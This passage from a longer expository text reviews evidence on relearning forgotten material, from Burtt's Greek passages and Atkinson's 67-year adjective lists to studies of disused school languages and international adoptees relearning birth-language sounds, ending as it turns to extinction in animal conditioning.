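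Another approach is to use material that people cannot recognise. Schacter describes an experiment in which Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc showed people geometric shapes for one millisecond each. People later did no better than chance at picking out the old shapes, but when asked which of two shapes they liked better, they tended to choose the old one. The experimenters did not have to sort remembered shapes from forgotten ones, so the result could not come from recognisable shapes misclassified as forgotten. An equivalent relearning experiment would wait until people recognised no more old pairs than they would by guessing, then have them relearn the whole list. The students in the 1980 experiment had not forgotten that much, since they correctly matched more than twice as many of the unrecalled pairs as they would have by guessing.

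## Case studies of relearning after years and decades

In the experiments on forgotten number–word pairs, participants waited two to five weeks before relearning. Few researchers can plan an experiment that lasts decades, so the evidence on longer intervals comes mostly from individuals, often psychologists or their relatives, and from studies of people who have stopped using a foreign language.

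### Greek passages read to an infant

The American psychologist Harold Burtt read passages of Greek aloud to his infant son, who could not have understood them. When the boy was about 8, 14 and 18, Burtt had him memorise some of these passages alongside Greek passages he had never heard. Burtt published the results in 1932, 1937 and 1941. The savings usually cited are 27 per cent at 8, 8 per cent at 14 and none at 18.

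These figures compare old and new passages learned at the same age, so the boy's growing skill at memorising cannot explain them. A general familiarity with the sound of Greek cannot explain them either, because it would have helped with both kinds of passage. But he might have found particular words in the old passages familiar without remembering their order. Passages made by shuffling the old words would have separated memory for the words from memory for their order.

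Ebbinghaus's formula would give almost the same saving at all three ages, but the saving for Burtt's son fell from more than a quarter to nothing in about ten years. The formula is based on one adult who learned syllables to a criterion, and it may not apply to sounds that a child heard but never tried to learn.

Some trace may have remained at 18 even though the saving was zero. Savings scores vary widely even under constant conditions, so a small saving could easily go unnoticed in one young man's results. He may also have memorised differently by then. A child of 8 might learn Greek as a string of sounds, while an 18-year-old might divide it into groups or invent meanings for the words. Any surviving memory of the sounds would then help him less, and part of the decline would reflect a change in how he learned. Still, the result counts against the idea that relearning can uncover anything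 a person has ever learned.

### Adjectives relearned after 67 years

In 1954, Richard Atkinson, later a prominent memory theorist, taught 84 people a list of adjectives in a fixed order for his doctoral research. A machine showed one adjective every two seconds, and each person tried to call out the next one. Atkinson scored the answers as he heard them, so he had to know the order by heart.

Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) tested whether Atkinson had kept any of this knowledge 67 years later in *Two case studies of very long-term retention*. Atkinson was one of the paper's four authors but did not know how the test worked. His colleagues made two lists of adjectives from the dissertation, keeping half of each list in its original order and scrambling the other half. The scrambled halves served the same purpose as a re-paired control, since Atkinson had once known all the words and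 only their order was new.

He learned a list of 12 adjectives on one day, with the half in its original order first, and a list of 14 on another, with the scrambled half first. He went through each list 15 times, trying to anticipate the next word. On average he got 2.9 words right in the original halves and 1.6 in the scrambled halves. He had wrongly assumed that the lists would mix words from the dissertation with words from elsewhere, and he reported that while relearning he was not aware that any of them came from it.

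Maxcey and colleagues call the result suggestive. They give no statistics, because such a small sample could have produced the difference by chance. They averaged the two sessions because whichever half came first had an advantage, but averaging cancels that advantage only if it was equally large both times. If coming first added two words in the session that began with the original order and one word in the other, the original order would gain one word on average and the scrambled order half a word. The original order would then come out half a word ahead without any memory from 1954. That is less than the 1.3-word difference Atkinson showed, but he learned only two lists, and some sequences of adjectives may be easier to learn. Researchers could check this by having other people learn the same lists for the first time.

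If Atkinson did remember something, it was the order of the words, although the words themselves no longer seemed special. Maxcey and colleagues suggest that later experience had interfered with his memory of the words but spared his memory of their order. He must have met adjectives such as "angry", "precise" and "timid" in countless settings since 1954, so he no longer associated them with the dissertation in particular. But he would rarely have met two of them one after the other, so the links between them were relatively undisturbed.

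Nobody tested whether Atkinson could recognise the original sequences. Maxcey and colleagues suspect that he would have done no better than chance, but without the test, his case cannot show that relearning detected a memory that recognition would have missed. They also think the result gives some support to the theory that long-unused memories still exist but people fail to retrieve them. A trace that had lost most of its strength would explain his modest advantage equally well. Maxcey and colleagues concede that it is probably impossible to test whether undisturbed memories are permanent in general, since retrieval after so long can fail for many reasons.

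### A search skill after 22 years

The same paper describes another of its authors, Denis Cousineau, who still recognised his old material. In 1998–99, he spent 74 one-hour sessions searching small displays for target shapes. The shapes were circles with four spokes and were new to him. Four were always targets and four were always distractors. Twenty-two years later, he did 15 sessions with the same shapes and then 15 with new ones of the same type.

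Cousineau made few mistakes at any stage, so his speed was the evidence that he remembered. When he returned after 22 years, his average response time was about what it had been in the twelfth search session of his original training, and it quickly approached his best level. His search slope, the extra time he needed for each additional shape in the display, had lasted even better and was close to where it had been at the end of his training. (Someone who takes 500 milliseconds with one shape and 590 with four has a slope of 30 milliseconds per shape.) With the new shapes, Cousineau had to learn to search quickly all over again, though he did better than he had as a beginner.

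The order of the sessions strengthens the case that he remembered the old shapes in particular, because the 15 sessions of practice he had just had should have helped him with the new ones. But the same order makes it hard to tell how long his general skill had lasted. Maxcey and colleagues attribute the better start with the new shapes to learning to learn, and he could have gained that benefit in those 15 sessions rather than in the 1990s.

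Cousineau had seen the shapes occasionally while preparing publications, and they felt very familiar to him before and during retraining. His results therefore show how well a practised skill can last, but not whether relearning can reveal a memory that other tests miss.

### School Spanish and other knowledge that people kept

Harry Bahrick's often-cited studies of what people remember from school measured recall and recognition, so they do not show how easily people could relearn what they had forgotten.

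Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991) review two studies of long-term memory in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*. In 1975, Bahrick and colleagues tested 392 former high-school students on the names and faces of their classmates, up to about 47 years after graduation. Recall of names declined steadily, but people scored about 90 per cent on recognition and matching tests for the first 15 years. In 1984, Bahrick tested people on Spanish they had learned at school up to 50 years before. Scores dropped over the first six years, stayed level until about 35 years after learning, and then declined again. After 50 years, people who had taken more courses and earned high grades still reached 80 per cent on some tests, although participants had generally not practised their Spanish.

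Bahrick called the knowledge that lasted through the level period a permastore. He argued that knowledge becomes this durable only after many learning sessions spread over time. The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that people might keep a general framework of a subject and reconstruct the details from it, which would only look like remembering them.

Conway and colleagues looked for evidence of such a framework in 373 people who had taken a university course in cognitive psychology up to ten years earlier. On Neisser's account, people should forget researchers' names faster than concepts because names fit less easily into a framework, and the former students did forget them faster. Memory for both names and concepts declined for about three years and then levelled off above chance. People who had never taken the course scored no better than chance, even when the experimenters encouraged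 them to make plausible guesses, so guessing does not explain what the former students knew.

Conway and colleagues also found that, at the longest intervals, the former students were unaware that they were remembering the course accurately. People who say they have forgotten a language completely may also be mistaken, so an experimenter has to test which words they still know before measuring savings for the others.

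### Relearning words from a disused language

De Bot and Stoessel (2000), in *In Search of Yesterday's Words*, used the savings method with two Germans who had learned Dutch as a second language in childhood and had not used it for 30 years. The researchers found that some vocabulary remained, including words whose traces were too weak for recall or recognition.

Dutch is a difficult language for testing savings in German speakers because the two languages share many cognates, or related words with similar forms. A German who has never studied Dutch could learn *appel* almost immediately because it resembles *Apfel*. Knowledge of other languages did strongly affect the results, but the two participants also seemed to have retained Dutch words that were not cognates. De Bot and Stoessel looked for evidence that relearning some words would bring back a whole set, but could not confirm it. They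 warned that real memory can be hard to distinguish from well-developed learning strategies.

De Bot, Martens and Stoessel (2004), in *Finding residual lexical knowledge*, studied American learners of German and Dutch learners of French. Both groups learned words they had apparently known and forgotten better than completely new ones, and they remembered the old words better on a delayed test. The experimenters chose old words that the students had probably learned before. If the students had never learned some of them, the comparison would understate the savings. It would overstate the savings if the old words were easier to learn anyway, which is a risk because language courses tend to teach common and useful words first.

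In the largest of these studies, *Savings in the Relearning of Second Language Vocabulary*, Hansen, Umeda and McKinney (2002) tested 304 people who had returned from Japan or Korea. They reported the strongest savings yet found for vocabulary. *Savings in the relearning of mission vocabulary* (2012), a later version, identifies the returnees as missionaries.

The savings seemed to be smaller in people who had been back longer, but these people were also older. Comparing old words with new ones corrects for a general decline in learning ability only if age affects both equally. Hansen's *The acquisition, attrition, and relearning of mission vocabulary* discusses a follow-up of some of the same people a decade later. A follow-up avoids comparing different people at different intervals, but the participants are also ten years older, and the first relearning session has refreshed some of their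 vocabulary.

People who had retained a larger vocabulary also showed larger savings. Hansen and colleagues describe this as a Matthew effect, in which those who already have more gain more. Perhaps people who learned the language better had stronger traces of the words they had forgotten. But the words they still knew could also have helped them relearn the others. The Japanese words for train and telephone, *densha* and *denwa*, both begin with an element that means electricity. Someone who has forgotten *densha* but still knows *denwa* can use this shared element to learn *densha* again, even if no trace of it has survived.

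### Four people relearn Irish

In *Second language attrition and the Savings Paradigm*, Geary (2024) reports each person's results separately, which makes these problems easier to examine. Her subjects were four adults in Germany, aged 45 to 50, who had learned Irish at school in Ireland and had barely used it for about 30 years.

Geary first tested the participants on 200 Irish words, mostly from a memoir they had all read for their final school examinations. They saw each English word and tried to produce the Irish one, then tried to translate the Irish versions of the words they had missed. Two weeks later, they studied up to 50 of the words they had failed both ways, along with 26 invented words that Geary presented as Irish. Each appeared with an English translation for eight seconds. After they had spent about an hour on another activity, she tested them again.

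One man, whom Geary calls Enda, knew 194 of the original 200 words, so he had almost nothing to relearn. She gave him an extra test of 69 less common words, and he relearned the 25 he missed. The table shows how many words each person knew at the start and how many they could produce in Irish after relearning.

| Person | Known at first test (%) | Old words recalled | Invented words recalled | Old words recalled a month later |
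|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enda | 97 | 17 of 25 | 4 of 26 | 4 of 25 |
| Ellen | 78.5 | 21 of 43 | 1 of 26 | 19 of 43 |
| Brendan | 42.5 | 30 of 50 | 0 of 26 | 9 of 50 |
| Cathy | 26.5 | 27 of 50 | 0 of 26 | 5 of 50 |

Enda's score on the first test shows knowledge he had never lost, as in the results Bahrick reported. For all four people, old words had a relearning advantage of 45 to 60 points over invented ones, too large to attribute to luck.

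The advantage for the old words may also have come from the first test, two weeks earlier, when Ellen, Brendan and Cathy saw those words but not the invented ones. Enda's extra test included the invented words as well, and he still had an advantage of 53 points, so having seen only the old words beforehand can't explain his result. Seeing the invented words beforehand may help explain why he learned more of them than the others did. Geary suggests that he also had good learning strategies and benefited from a shorter list.

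The invented words are also a weak control because, unlike real Irish words, they have no related words in the language, however convincing their spelling. Enda, with his large vocabulary, could have connected many of the forgotten words to ones he still knew. Geary used invented words because she could be certain that nobody had learned them, which would be hard to establish for rare Irish words. The control was also extremely hard, since three of the four people recalled at most one invented word. By comparison, Groninger and Groninger's students recalled about a quarter of their re-paired items. Geary's results show that the old words were much easier to learn, but not how much of this ease came from having once known them.

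The results also don't show savings for words that people couldn't recognise. Geary's recognition test required people to supply the English translation, which is cued recall in the other direction. People might have recognised some of the words they failed to translate if they had been given a matching test.

Geary concludes that the participants had trouble accessing the words but had not lost them. Her data do not favour that explanation over weakened memories, because relearning supplied the answers, which could help in either case. A month later, without further study, Enda, Brendan and Cathy recalled only 10 to 18 per cent of the old words. Ellen recalled 44 per cent, almost as many as on the day she relearned them. All four relearned the words again after a year, and the old words still had an advantage over the invented ones. Ellen, Brendan and Cathy together then recalled 84 of 143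 old words and 2 of 78 invented ones.

### Re-exposure and the choice of cases

Nobody can track everything a person reads and hears for 30 years. Enda sometimes listened to Irish-language radio, and even the others could have met an Irish word on a visit home or in a song. Chance encounters can refresh real words but not invented ones, so they inflate the apparent savings, and the invented-word control can't correct for this. Atkinson's case is less vulnerable. He must have met his adjectives often, but seldom in the order of the 1954 lists, so ordinary reading is unlikely to have favoured that order over the scrambled one.

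The cases also differ in too many ways to show what makes a memory last. Atkinson mastered his lists as an adult, while Burtt's son heard Greek passively before he could understand it. If Atkinson did retain something for 67 years, the difference between their results could come from age, how thoroughly they learned, or other differences between the two people. Even among Geary's four subjects, who had followed the same school syllabus and were tested in the same way, Ellen retained about four times the share of her relearned words after a month that Cathy did.

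Published cases probably also overstate how much savings remain after long intervals. Maxcey and colleagues justify reporting Atkinson's results without statistics on the grounds that scientists do not plan memory experiments with intervals of 67 years. That is a fair reason to publish an unusual observation, but a psychologist who tried an old list after 40 years and found no savings would have had much less reason to write about it. Nobody knows how many have tried.

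Burtt's study is less open to this objection. He started reading to his son years before he could know the outcome, and he published the result from when his son was 18 even though the savings had disappeared. Press coverage could still have left people with only the encouraging part, because Science News' *Original Greek Read to Infant in Lengthy Test of Memory* (1932) appeared nine years before the final report. The savings effect in Hansen and colleagues' study also does not depend on one remarkable memory, since it comes from 304 people.

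## International adoptees and the birth language they forgot

Researchers know the age at which international adoptees stopped hearing their birth language, which they don't know in studies of disused school languages. A Korean child adopted by a family in France or the Netherlands goes almost overnight from hearing only Korean to hearing hardly any. Most adoptees then grow up among people who don't speak their birth language, whereas the four people who relearned Irish could still have heard it on the radio or on visits home.

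International adoptees forget their birth language quickly. According to research reviewed in *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017), children who could already speak began to lose words within months of adoption. As adults, adoptees remember nothing of the language. Most catch up with local children in the new language within a year or two, and some overtake them.

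International adoption is a natural experiment. Nobody tested what the children knew before they left, so there is no equivalent of learning a list to a criterion. Researchers also can't re-pair the parts of a language as Nelson re-paired numbers and nouns, so they usually compare adoptees with people who grew up speaking the adoptive language and never learned the birth language. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how motivated they are to do well on a test of Korean.

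### Adults who seemed to have kept nothing

The first well-known studies found no trace of the birth language. In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested young adults in France who had left Korea between the ages of three and nine. According to PsyPost, the adoptees could not tell spoken Korean sentences from sentences in Japanese, Polish or other languages. Brain scans taken while they listened to Korean looked like those of French people who had never been exposed to it.

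In 2004, Valérie Ventureyra, Pallier and Hi-Yon Yoo tested whether Korean adoptees could hear the differences between Korean speech sounds. The adoptees did no better than the control listeners.

These results are striking because a nine-year-old already speaks their first language fluently. If years of speaking Korean had left no trace, a few months of hearing it as a baby should not leave one either. Some researchers concluded that losing the first language might even allow adoptees to learn the next one so well.

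But neither study tested relearning. Pallier's subjects listened to sentences, and Ventureyra's only had to tell sounds apart. So both results support the weakest of the three claims about forgetting, that people failed these particular tests. They don't show whether the adoptees would have learned Korean faster than other French people.

### Learning Korean consonants again

In *Early childhood language memory in the speech perception of international adoptees*, Oh, Au and Jun (2010) tested 25 people in the second week of a first university course in Korean. Twelve were adoptees, and all but one of them had joined American families before their first birthday. The other 13 had never been exposed to Korean before the course. The adoptees were better at identifying some Korean speech sounds.

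Oh and colleagues concluded that relearning a language can help people access early memories of it. However, they tested everyone only after lessons had begun, so the adoptees could have been ahead from the start. Adoptees who sign up for a course in their birth language may also have taken an interest in it beforehand.

In a larger experiment in the Netherlands, Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017, *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*) compared 29 Dutch-speaking adoptees from Korea (average age 32) with 29 Dutch controls before, during and after training. They trained both groups to tell apart the three kinds of *t* in Korean, called fortis, lenis and aspirated, a distinction that Dutch lacks. The three differ in how soon the vocal folds start to vibrate after the consonant is released, and in the pitch at the start of the next vowel. The Korean words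 for "daughter", "moon" and "mask" differ only in which *t* they begin with.

The training took 13 sessions over 10 to 12 days. Each session had 75 trials, in which people heard an invented word, chose which of three kinds of *t* it began with, and found out whether they were right. The tests also included the three corresponding kinds of *p* and *k*, which the training did not cover. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, from Choi and her colleagues' supplementary data. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

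| Consonants | Group | Before training | Midway | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* (trained) | Adoptees | 38.5 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| *t* (trained) | Controls | 38.3 | 43.7 | 49.7 |
| *p* (untrained) | Adoptees | 39.9 | 45.6 | 49.5 |
| *p* (untrained) | Controls | 39.6 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| *k* (untrained) | Adoptees | 39.1 | 46.7 | 49.8 |
| *k* (untrained) | Controls | 37.2 | 38.4 | 44.9 |

Before training, the adoptees were as poor at the trained consonants as the controls, who had never learned Korean. By the midway test, the adoptees had gained 12.1 points and the controls 5.4. The adoptees were already doing about as well as the controls did at the end of the course, so they had needed less training to reach the same level. This is savings in Ebbinghaus's sense, except that the adoptees' relearning is compared with other people's learning instead of their own original learning.

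Neither group came close to mastering the distinction, on which native speakers of Korean scored about 96 per cent. The gap between the groups is also modest compared with the differences between individuals. Each group's midway average for the trained consonants has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 6.9-point gap has a standard error of about 3.5. Each person's improvement on their own earlier score is better evidence, and the adoptees reliably improved more.

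The groups were not perfectly matched. Women and younger people did better at this task, and 72 per cent of the adoptees were women, compared with 55 per cent of the controls. But the imbalance explains little of the difference in gains. By the midway test, averaged over all the consonants, female adoptees had gained 8.2 points and female controls 2.4, close to the full groups' gains of about 8.5 and 2.7. With fewer people, though, the comparison among women narrowly missed statistical significance across participants. Among the younger half of each group, the adoptees gained 10.2 points and the controls 1.5, a clear difference.

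Later contact with Korean is also an unlikely explanation. Sixteen of the adoptees had visited Korea, for 9 to 28 days in total or per trip, but so had 15 of the controls. Many controls were siblings or partners of adoptees, and these controls did no better than the others.

### A few months of exposure and several years

Fourteen of the adoptees had left Korea at three to five months old. The other 15 had left at 17 months or later, the oldest at almost six. Some of the older children may have known hundreds of words and spoken in sentences, yet the two groups benefited equally from their early exposure.

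Choi and colleagues argue from the youngest group's results that babies are already learning the sound system of their language at three to five months, since this learning still helped people some 28 years later. Many researchers had concluded that babies know nothing about this system until they start learning words, because babies under six months can still distinguish many speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. Babies begin to specialise, as adults do, by nine or ten months.

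Burtt's son also heard a foreign language in infancy, and his savings for Greek had vanished by the age of 18. But memory for a sound system could easily outlast memory for a text. Burtt's son had heard a few passages and later had to memorise them word for word, whereas the Korean adoptees had heard the three kinds of consonant all day from everyone who spoke to them, and as adults they only had to tell them apart.

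Several years of Korean left no more benefit than a few months did, which is harder to explain, because in most word-list experiments more learning left more savings. The groups had only 14 and 15 people, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. The early group was also younger at testing and almost entirely female, and the researchers could adjust for these differences only statistically. If more exposure makes no difference, either babies learn the essential part within months or the advantage comes from something else that adoptees share.

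Choi and colleagues argue that adoptees keep abstract knowledge, such as the fact that a consonant can come in three kinds, rather than recordings of the words they once heard. If adoptees had kept recordings, those who left Korea later should have had more of them. Adoptees also did better on the untrained *p* and *k* sounds, which suggests to Choi and colleagues that they had learned a general distinction.

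That second argument has a gap, because the adoptees had heard the *p* and *k* sounds in Korea along with the three kinds of *t*. Although the training left out *p* and *k*, practice with the *t* sounds could have revived separate memories of them. To test for an abstract rule, an experimenter would need a similar three-way distinction among consonants that don't occur in Korean.

### Pronouncing the sounds

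In the companion study on pronunciation, the same 58 people repeated Korean syllables in the first and last training sessions. They had no training in pronunciation. Thirty Korean listeners tried to identify the consonants, and 30 others rated how well they were pronounced. The listeners did not know who was speaking or when each recording was made.

The listeners identified both groups' consonants about equally well in the first recordings, but in the later ones they identified the adoptees' consonants better and rated them higher. Choi and colleagues concluded that what the adoptees retained from hearing Korean also helped them speak it. Adoptees who left Korea as young babies, having never produced a Korean word, did at least as well as the other adoptees.

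However, the result depends on the analysis. When the researchers treated the listeners as the sample, they found that other Koreans would probably hear the same difference between these particular speakers. When they treated the speakers as the sample, to test whether other adoptees would outperform other controls, they found no reliable difference in identification or ratings, because people within each group varied so much. The second analysis matters more because the claim is about adoptees in general, and it doesn't support that claim.

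The study also found that adoptees who had improved most at hearing the sounds tended to pronounce them better, while the controls showed no such pattern. This fits the idea of a shared store of knowledge. But the link was already present in the first recordings, so some adoptees may simply have been better at both tasks. One unusual adoptee contributed a good deal to that early link.

### Hindi, Zulu and Chinese

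In 2009, Bowers, Mattys and Gage reported a similar effect in native English speakers who had been exposed to Hindi or Zulu in childhood. According to Choi and colleagues' summary in the pronunciation paper, these adults received short training on sounds from those languages that English doesn't distinguish, and improved more than people without the early exposure. The result suggests that the effect does not depend on adoption or on Korean.

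In 2011, Singh and colleagues reported results similar to those of the Dutch experiment for eight children whom American families had adopted from India. Before training, neither the adoptees nor American-born children could hear a distinction found in the adoptees' birth language but not in English. After a short training session, the adoptees heard it better than the American-born children. Eight adoptees are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

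Zhou, Broersma and Cutler (2021) found the same pattern in a larger study, *Asymmetric memory for birth language perception versus production in young international adoptees*. Over two weeks, they trained 46 Chinese adoptees in the Netherlands, aged four to ten, and 47 Dutch children on two Chinese distinctions that Dutch lacks. One was a difference in tone, the pitch pattern that can change the meaning of a Chinese syllable. Both groups scored equally badly at first, but only the adoptees improved with training.

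The adopted children, however, were better than the Dutch children at imitating the Chinese sounds even before training, whereas the adults from Korea had shown no such lead. Zhou and colleagues suggest that children can still remember some general movements of speech that adults have lost. The children had also left their birth country much more recently than the adults.

### Brain responses to Chinese tones

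Brain scans offer another way to look for traces of a forgotten language. In *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language* (2014), Pierce, Klein and colleagues scanned the brains of young people aged 10 to 17 while they judged Chinese tones. The adoptees among them had left China at 12.8 months on average and had heard only French since. Their brain activity resembled that of Chinese-French bilinguals, not that of people who had only ever spoken French.

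This seems to contradict the 2003 scans, but the tasks differed. Pallier's subjects listened to whole sentences, while Pierce's had to attend to one feature of the language, its tones, and had practised with them beforehand. Age at adoption can't easily explain the difference, because the Koreans in France had used their birth language for years longer and should have kept more of it.

In *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021) tested adoptees without giving them any practice. The 19 adults had moved from China to Sweden at an average age of 18 months and had heard almost no Chinese for more than 15 years. A few had made short visits or had some lessons in the first years of school, but none knew any Chinese. They watched a silent comedy while syllables played through earphones and electrodes on the scalp recorded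 their brain activity. Most of the syllables were the same, but occasionally one differed in its Chinese tone or in a vowel that Swedish distinguishes and Chinese does not.

An unexpected sound produces a small negative dip in the recording within about a third of a second, even in someone who isn't paying attention. In native Chinese speakers, the dip was larger for the tone than for the vowel. Swedes showed no reliable difference. The adoptees resembled the Chinese speakers, although the difference between their two responses was smaller.

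So researchers can detect the trace, if it is one, without any relearning. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because they compared each person's response to the tone with the same person's response to the vowel. The difference could be larger in the adoptees than in the Swedes because the adoptees respond more strongly to the tone, less strongly to the Swedish vowel, or both. A weaker response to the vowel would still reflect their early history, but it would not show a memory of Chinese tones.

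Norrman and colleagues also found that another kind of brain activity increased when the adoptees heard the tones. They interpret this as a sign that the adoptees suppress a sensitivity that would distract them from Swedish. An earlier finding in *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language* (Pierce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) may be related. When adopted children held French speech sounds in memory, they did as well as other French speakers but used additional brain regions that researchers associate with cognitive control. Suppression may explain both results, though the activity in the Swedish study could also indicate attention. The word "irreversible" in the Swedish study's title goes further than the data, since the researchers measured people only once and didn't try to reverse any changes.

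The newest evidence comes from a study by Elise Barbeau, Denise Klein and colleagues of 36 adoptees from China who had grown up speaking French (Petrova, 2026, *The hidden architecture of forgotten first languages in the human brain*). The adoptees had a more even balance between the left and right sides of the brain in two bundles of nerve fibres important for language than people who spoke only French. People who spoke both Mandarin and French showed the same balance, but those who spoke English and French did not, so knowing two languages is not enough to produce it.

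Ancestry could explain the differences, because the adoptees and the Mandarin speakers were of Asian descent and most of the others were white. The researchers found no difference in total brain size between the groups, but this doesn't rule out inherited differences in particular bundles. Stronger evidence against this explanation comes from earlier studies in which white adults who learned a tonal language showed similar changes. The study lacked an obvious comparison group, French speakers of Chinese descent whose families had spoken only French to them from birth.

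None of these brain studies shows that the people with the most Chinese-like responses would relearn Chinese fastest. Zhou's adopted children could not identify Chinese sounds better than Dutch children until they had practised, so a person's brain can respond unusually to a sound even when the person is no better at identifying it. An experimenter could test for a link by recording people's brain responses before training them. If the responses predicted who learned fastest, the brain recordings and the relearning tests would probably be detecting the same trace.

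A small American study did find better performance without training. Chang, Perrachione and Lim reported in *Evidence for preserved phonetic sensitivity to lexical tones in Chinese international adoptees* (2023) that nine adoptees identified and distinguished pitch patterns better than native English speakers, though not as well as native Mandarin speakers. But six of the nine had had some exposure to Mandarin since their adoption, one of them for 11 years. Chang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because scores on a Mandarin proficiency test did not reliably predict performance. Yet their own figures show a strong correlation (0.78) between those scores and the ability to tell spoken tones apart. Later study of Mandarin could well account for much of the adoptees' advantage on that task.

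### A head start that other learners can make up

Park (2015) appears to conflict with the relearning studies. According to Choi and colleagues' review, it tested people who had been studying Korean for about two years and found that adoptees perceived Korean sounds no better than other students did. Oh and colleagues had found an advantage in the second week of study. A lasting benefit from early exposure should perhaps still be there after two years.

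If early exposure gives adoptees only a head start, their advantage could be undetectable before a language course, appear during it and later disappear. As an invented example, suppose that early exposure is worth 8 hours of practice, and that test scores start to rise only after 10 hours and stop rising after 60. Before the course, adoptees have the equivalent of 8 hours and other students have none, so both groups do equally badly. After 20 hours of lessons, the adoptees have 28 and the others 20, so the adoptees score higher. After 200 hours, both groups are well past 60 and score the same.

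This explanation requires the starting threshold. Without it, a head start would have given the Korean adoptees higher scores before training, but they did not score higher. A subthreshold trace would produce this pattern, and so would a temporary increase in learning speed.

In the Dutch experiment, the gap between adoptees and controls partly followed the expected rise and fall. On the trained consonants, it was 0.2 points before training, 6.9 midway and 3.7 at the end. The controls were catching up in the second half, when they gained 6.0 points on these consonants and the adoptees gained 2.8. The gaps for *p* and *k* also narrowed in that half.

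This fits Park's result only loosely. Given the size of the standard errors, the narrowing could be due to chance. Neither group was near the level of native speakers, so running out of things to learn does not explain why the adoptees slowed down. The last three training sessions also mixed several voices, which may have affected the groups differently. Park tested different people, and the least successful of them may have given up before the second year. A better test would follow the same students from the first lesson to the end of the second year to see whether the adoptees' lead appears and then disappears.

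Even a temporary head start in relearning would be evidence that adoptees had retained something of their birth language. It would also explain why studies can miss this retained knowledge if they test only experienced learners or people who have had no lessons.

### Are adoptees better at learning any speech sounds?

Adoptees dealt with two sound systems early in life, which might have made them better at learning speech sounds in general. Their advantage would then come from this general skill rather than from a memory of Korean. This is plausible because Tremblay and Sabourin found in 2012 that people who knew two or more languages learned difficult Hindi consonants better than people who knew only English.

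Choi and colleagues ran two kinds of test with the same 29 adoptees and 29 controls. In *Enhanced processing of a lost language*, Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2015) asked them to judge whether pairs of words were the same or different. Some pairs differed in their Korean consonants, and others in the length of a vowel or consonant, which distinguishes words in Japanese. The adoptees did no better than the controls in either language, so they do not seem to be unusually good at telling speech sounds apart.

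This result also agrees with that of Ventureyra, who had used the same general kind of task. Choi and colleagues suggest that people can compare two sounds by ear without knowing which category either belongs to, so the task may not draw on what adoptees retain. That can't be the whole explanation, because knowing Korean helps a great deal with this task. On the hardest Korean pairs, native speakers were right 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 39.7 per cent for the adoptees and 45.6 per cent for the Dutch controls. What the adoptees had retained was either too little or the wrong kind of knowledge to help them, even after days of training that had improved their ability to name the same consonants.

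The second test is closer to the original experiment. In *Phonetic learning is not enhanced by sequential exposure to more than one language*, Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2018) trained the same people to identify three Japanese patterns of long and short sounds. None of them had been exposed to Japanese. This training ran alongside the Korean training and had the same number of sessions. Both groups improved, and Choi and colleagues found no reliable difference between them before, during or after training.

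The researchers conclude that the adoptees' advantage in Korean comes from memory. In their view, bilinguals learn new sounds better because they constantly have to keep their two languages apart. Adoptees never do this, because one language replaces the other.

The Japanese training also helps control for motivation. Adoptees might try harder at what they believe is their birth language, but participants may well have assumed that the Japanese sounds were Korean too. If so, the adoptees should have tried equally hard at both languages.

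The Japanese result weakens the rival explanation but does not rule it out. Averaged over the three tests and the three patterns, the adoptees scored about 69 per cent and the controls about 65. That gap could easily be due to chance, but it is as large as the average gap for the trained Korean consonants over the same three tests (47.5 and 43.9 per cent). The Korean gap, however, opened only after training began, while in Japanese the two groups improved at a similar rate. To show that the advantage is specific to Korean, the researchers would have to compare the adoptees' extra improvement over the controls in the two languages directly, but the 2018 paper analyses the Japanese results on their own.

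Japanese length also differs greatly in kind from the distinction among the three Korean consonants, so someone could have a general gift for learning consonants that doesn't help them judge length. The Hindi consonants that Tremblay and Sabourin used would be a closer comparison, since experience of several languages is known to help with those.

### Sounds, but so far not words or grammar

Studies have shown that adoptees keep some knowledge of the sounds of their birth language, but there is no comparable evidence for words. After the Korean training, Choi and colleagues played adoptees and controls ten words that Korean babies typically understand before their first birthday, such as those for "food", "bath" and "peekaboo", and asked them to choose the right Dutch translation from three. The adoptees got 46 per cent right and the controls 48. Both groups beat the 33 per cent expected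 from guessing, perhaps because some of the words sound like what they mean.

People who had left Korea at 17 months or later would once have known many of these words, but they scored 43 per cent, while those who had left as young babies scored 50 per cent. In the American study, Chang and colleagues looked for a less deliberate sign of word knowledge. People heard the words for "high" and "low" in a high or low voice and had to judge its pitch. Anyone who understands the word is slower when its meaning conflicts with the pitch. Native Mandarin speakers were reliably slower when Mandarin words conflicted with the pitch, but the adoptees were not, although most had since studied or heard some Mandarin.

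These tests checked whether people still recognised or reacted to words, as the tests of 2003 and 2004 had done for sounds. People no longer did, but the tests didn't measure whether they would relearn those words faster than new ones. The adoptees in the Dutch experiment had also shown no sign of knowing the consonants until they started to practise.

A relearning experiment with words could use a better control than the studies of sounds have had. Adoptees from Korea could study Korean words that toddlers there usually know, along with equally easy words that toddlers rarely hear. Dutch people would study the same words, to show whether the toddlers' words are easier for anyone to learn. If the adoptees found the toddlers' words easier and the Dutch did not, neither a general talent for languages nor greater enthusiasm for Korean could explain the result. Adoptees who left at three or older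 would be the most informative subjects, because they had learned the most words before leaving. The same design could be used for grammar, comparing word orders or endings that children master early with others that they learn only at school.

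## Extinguished responses in animals: recovery and rapid reacquisition

In animal experiments, unlike in studies of adoptees, researchers can control the first learning, the relearning and what happens in between. Most of these experiments use conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts an outcome.

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov repeatedly sounded a metronome shortly before feeding a dog, until the dog salivated at the sound before any food arrived. This is a conditioned response. Pavlov then sounded the metronome for 30 seconds at a time without feeding the dog, and counted the drops of saliva. The dog salivated less and less. Psychologists call this extinction, the decline of a conditioned response when the signal repeatedly comes without the outcome that used to follow it.

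A dog whose response to a metronome has been extinguished may have lost the connection between metronome and food, or it may have kept the connection and also learned that the metronome no longer brings food. Pavlov thought extinction was caused by inhibition, which builds up gradually and suppresses the response without destroying it.

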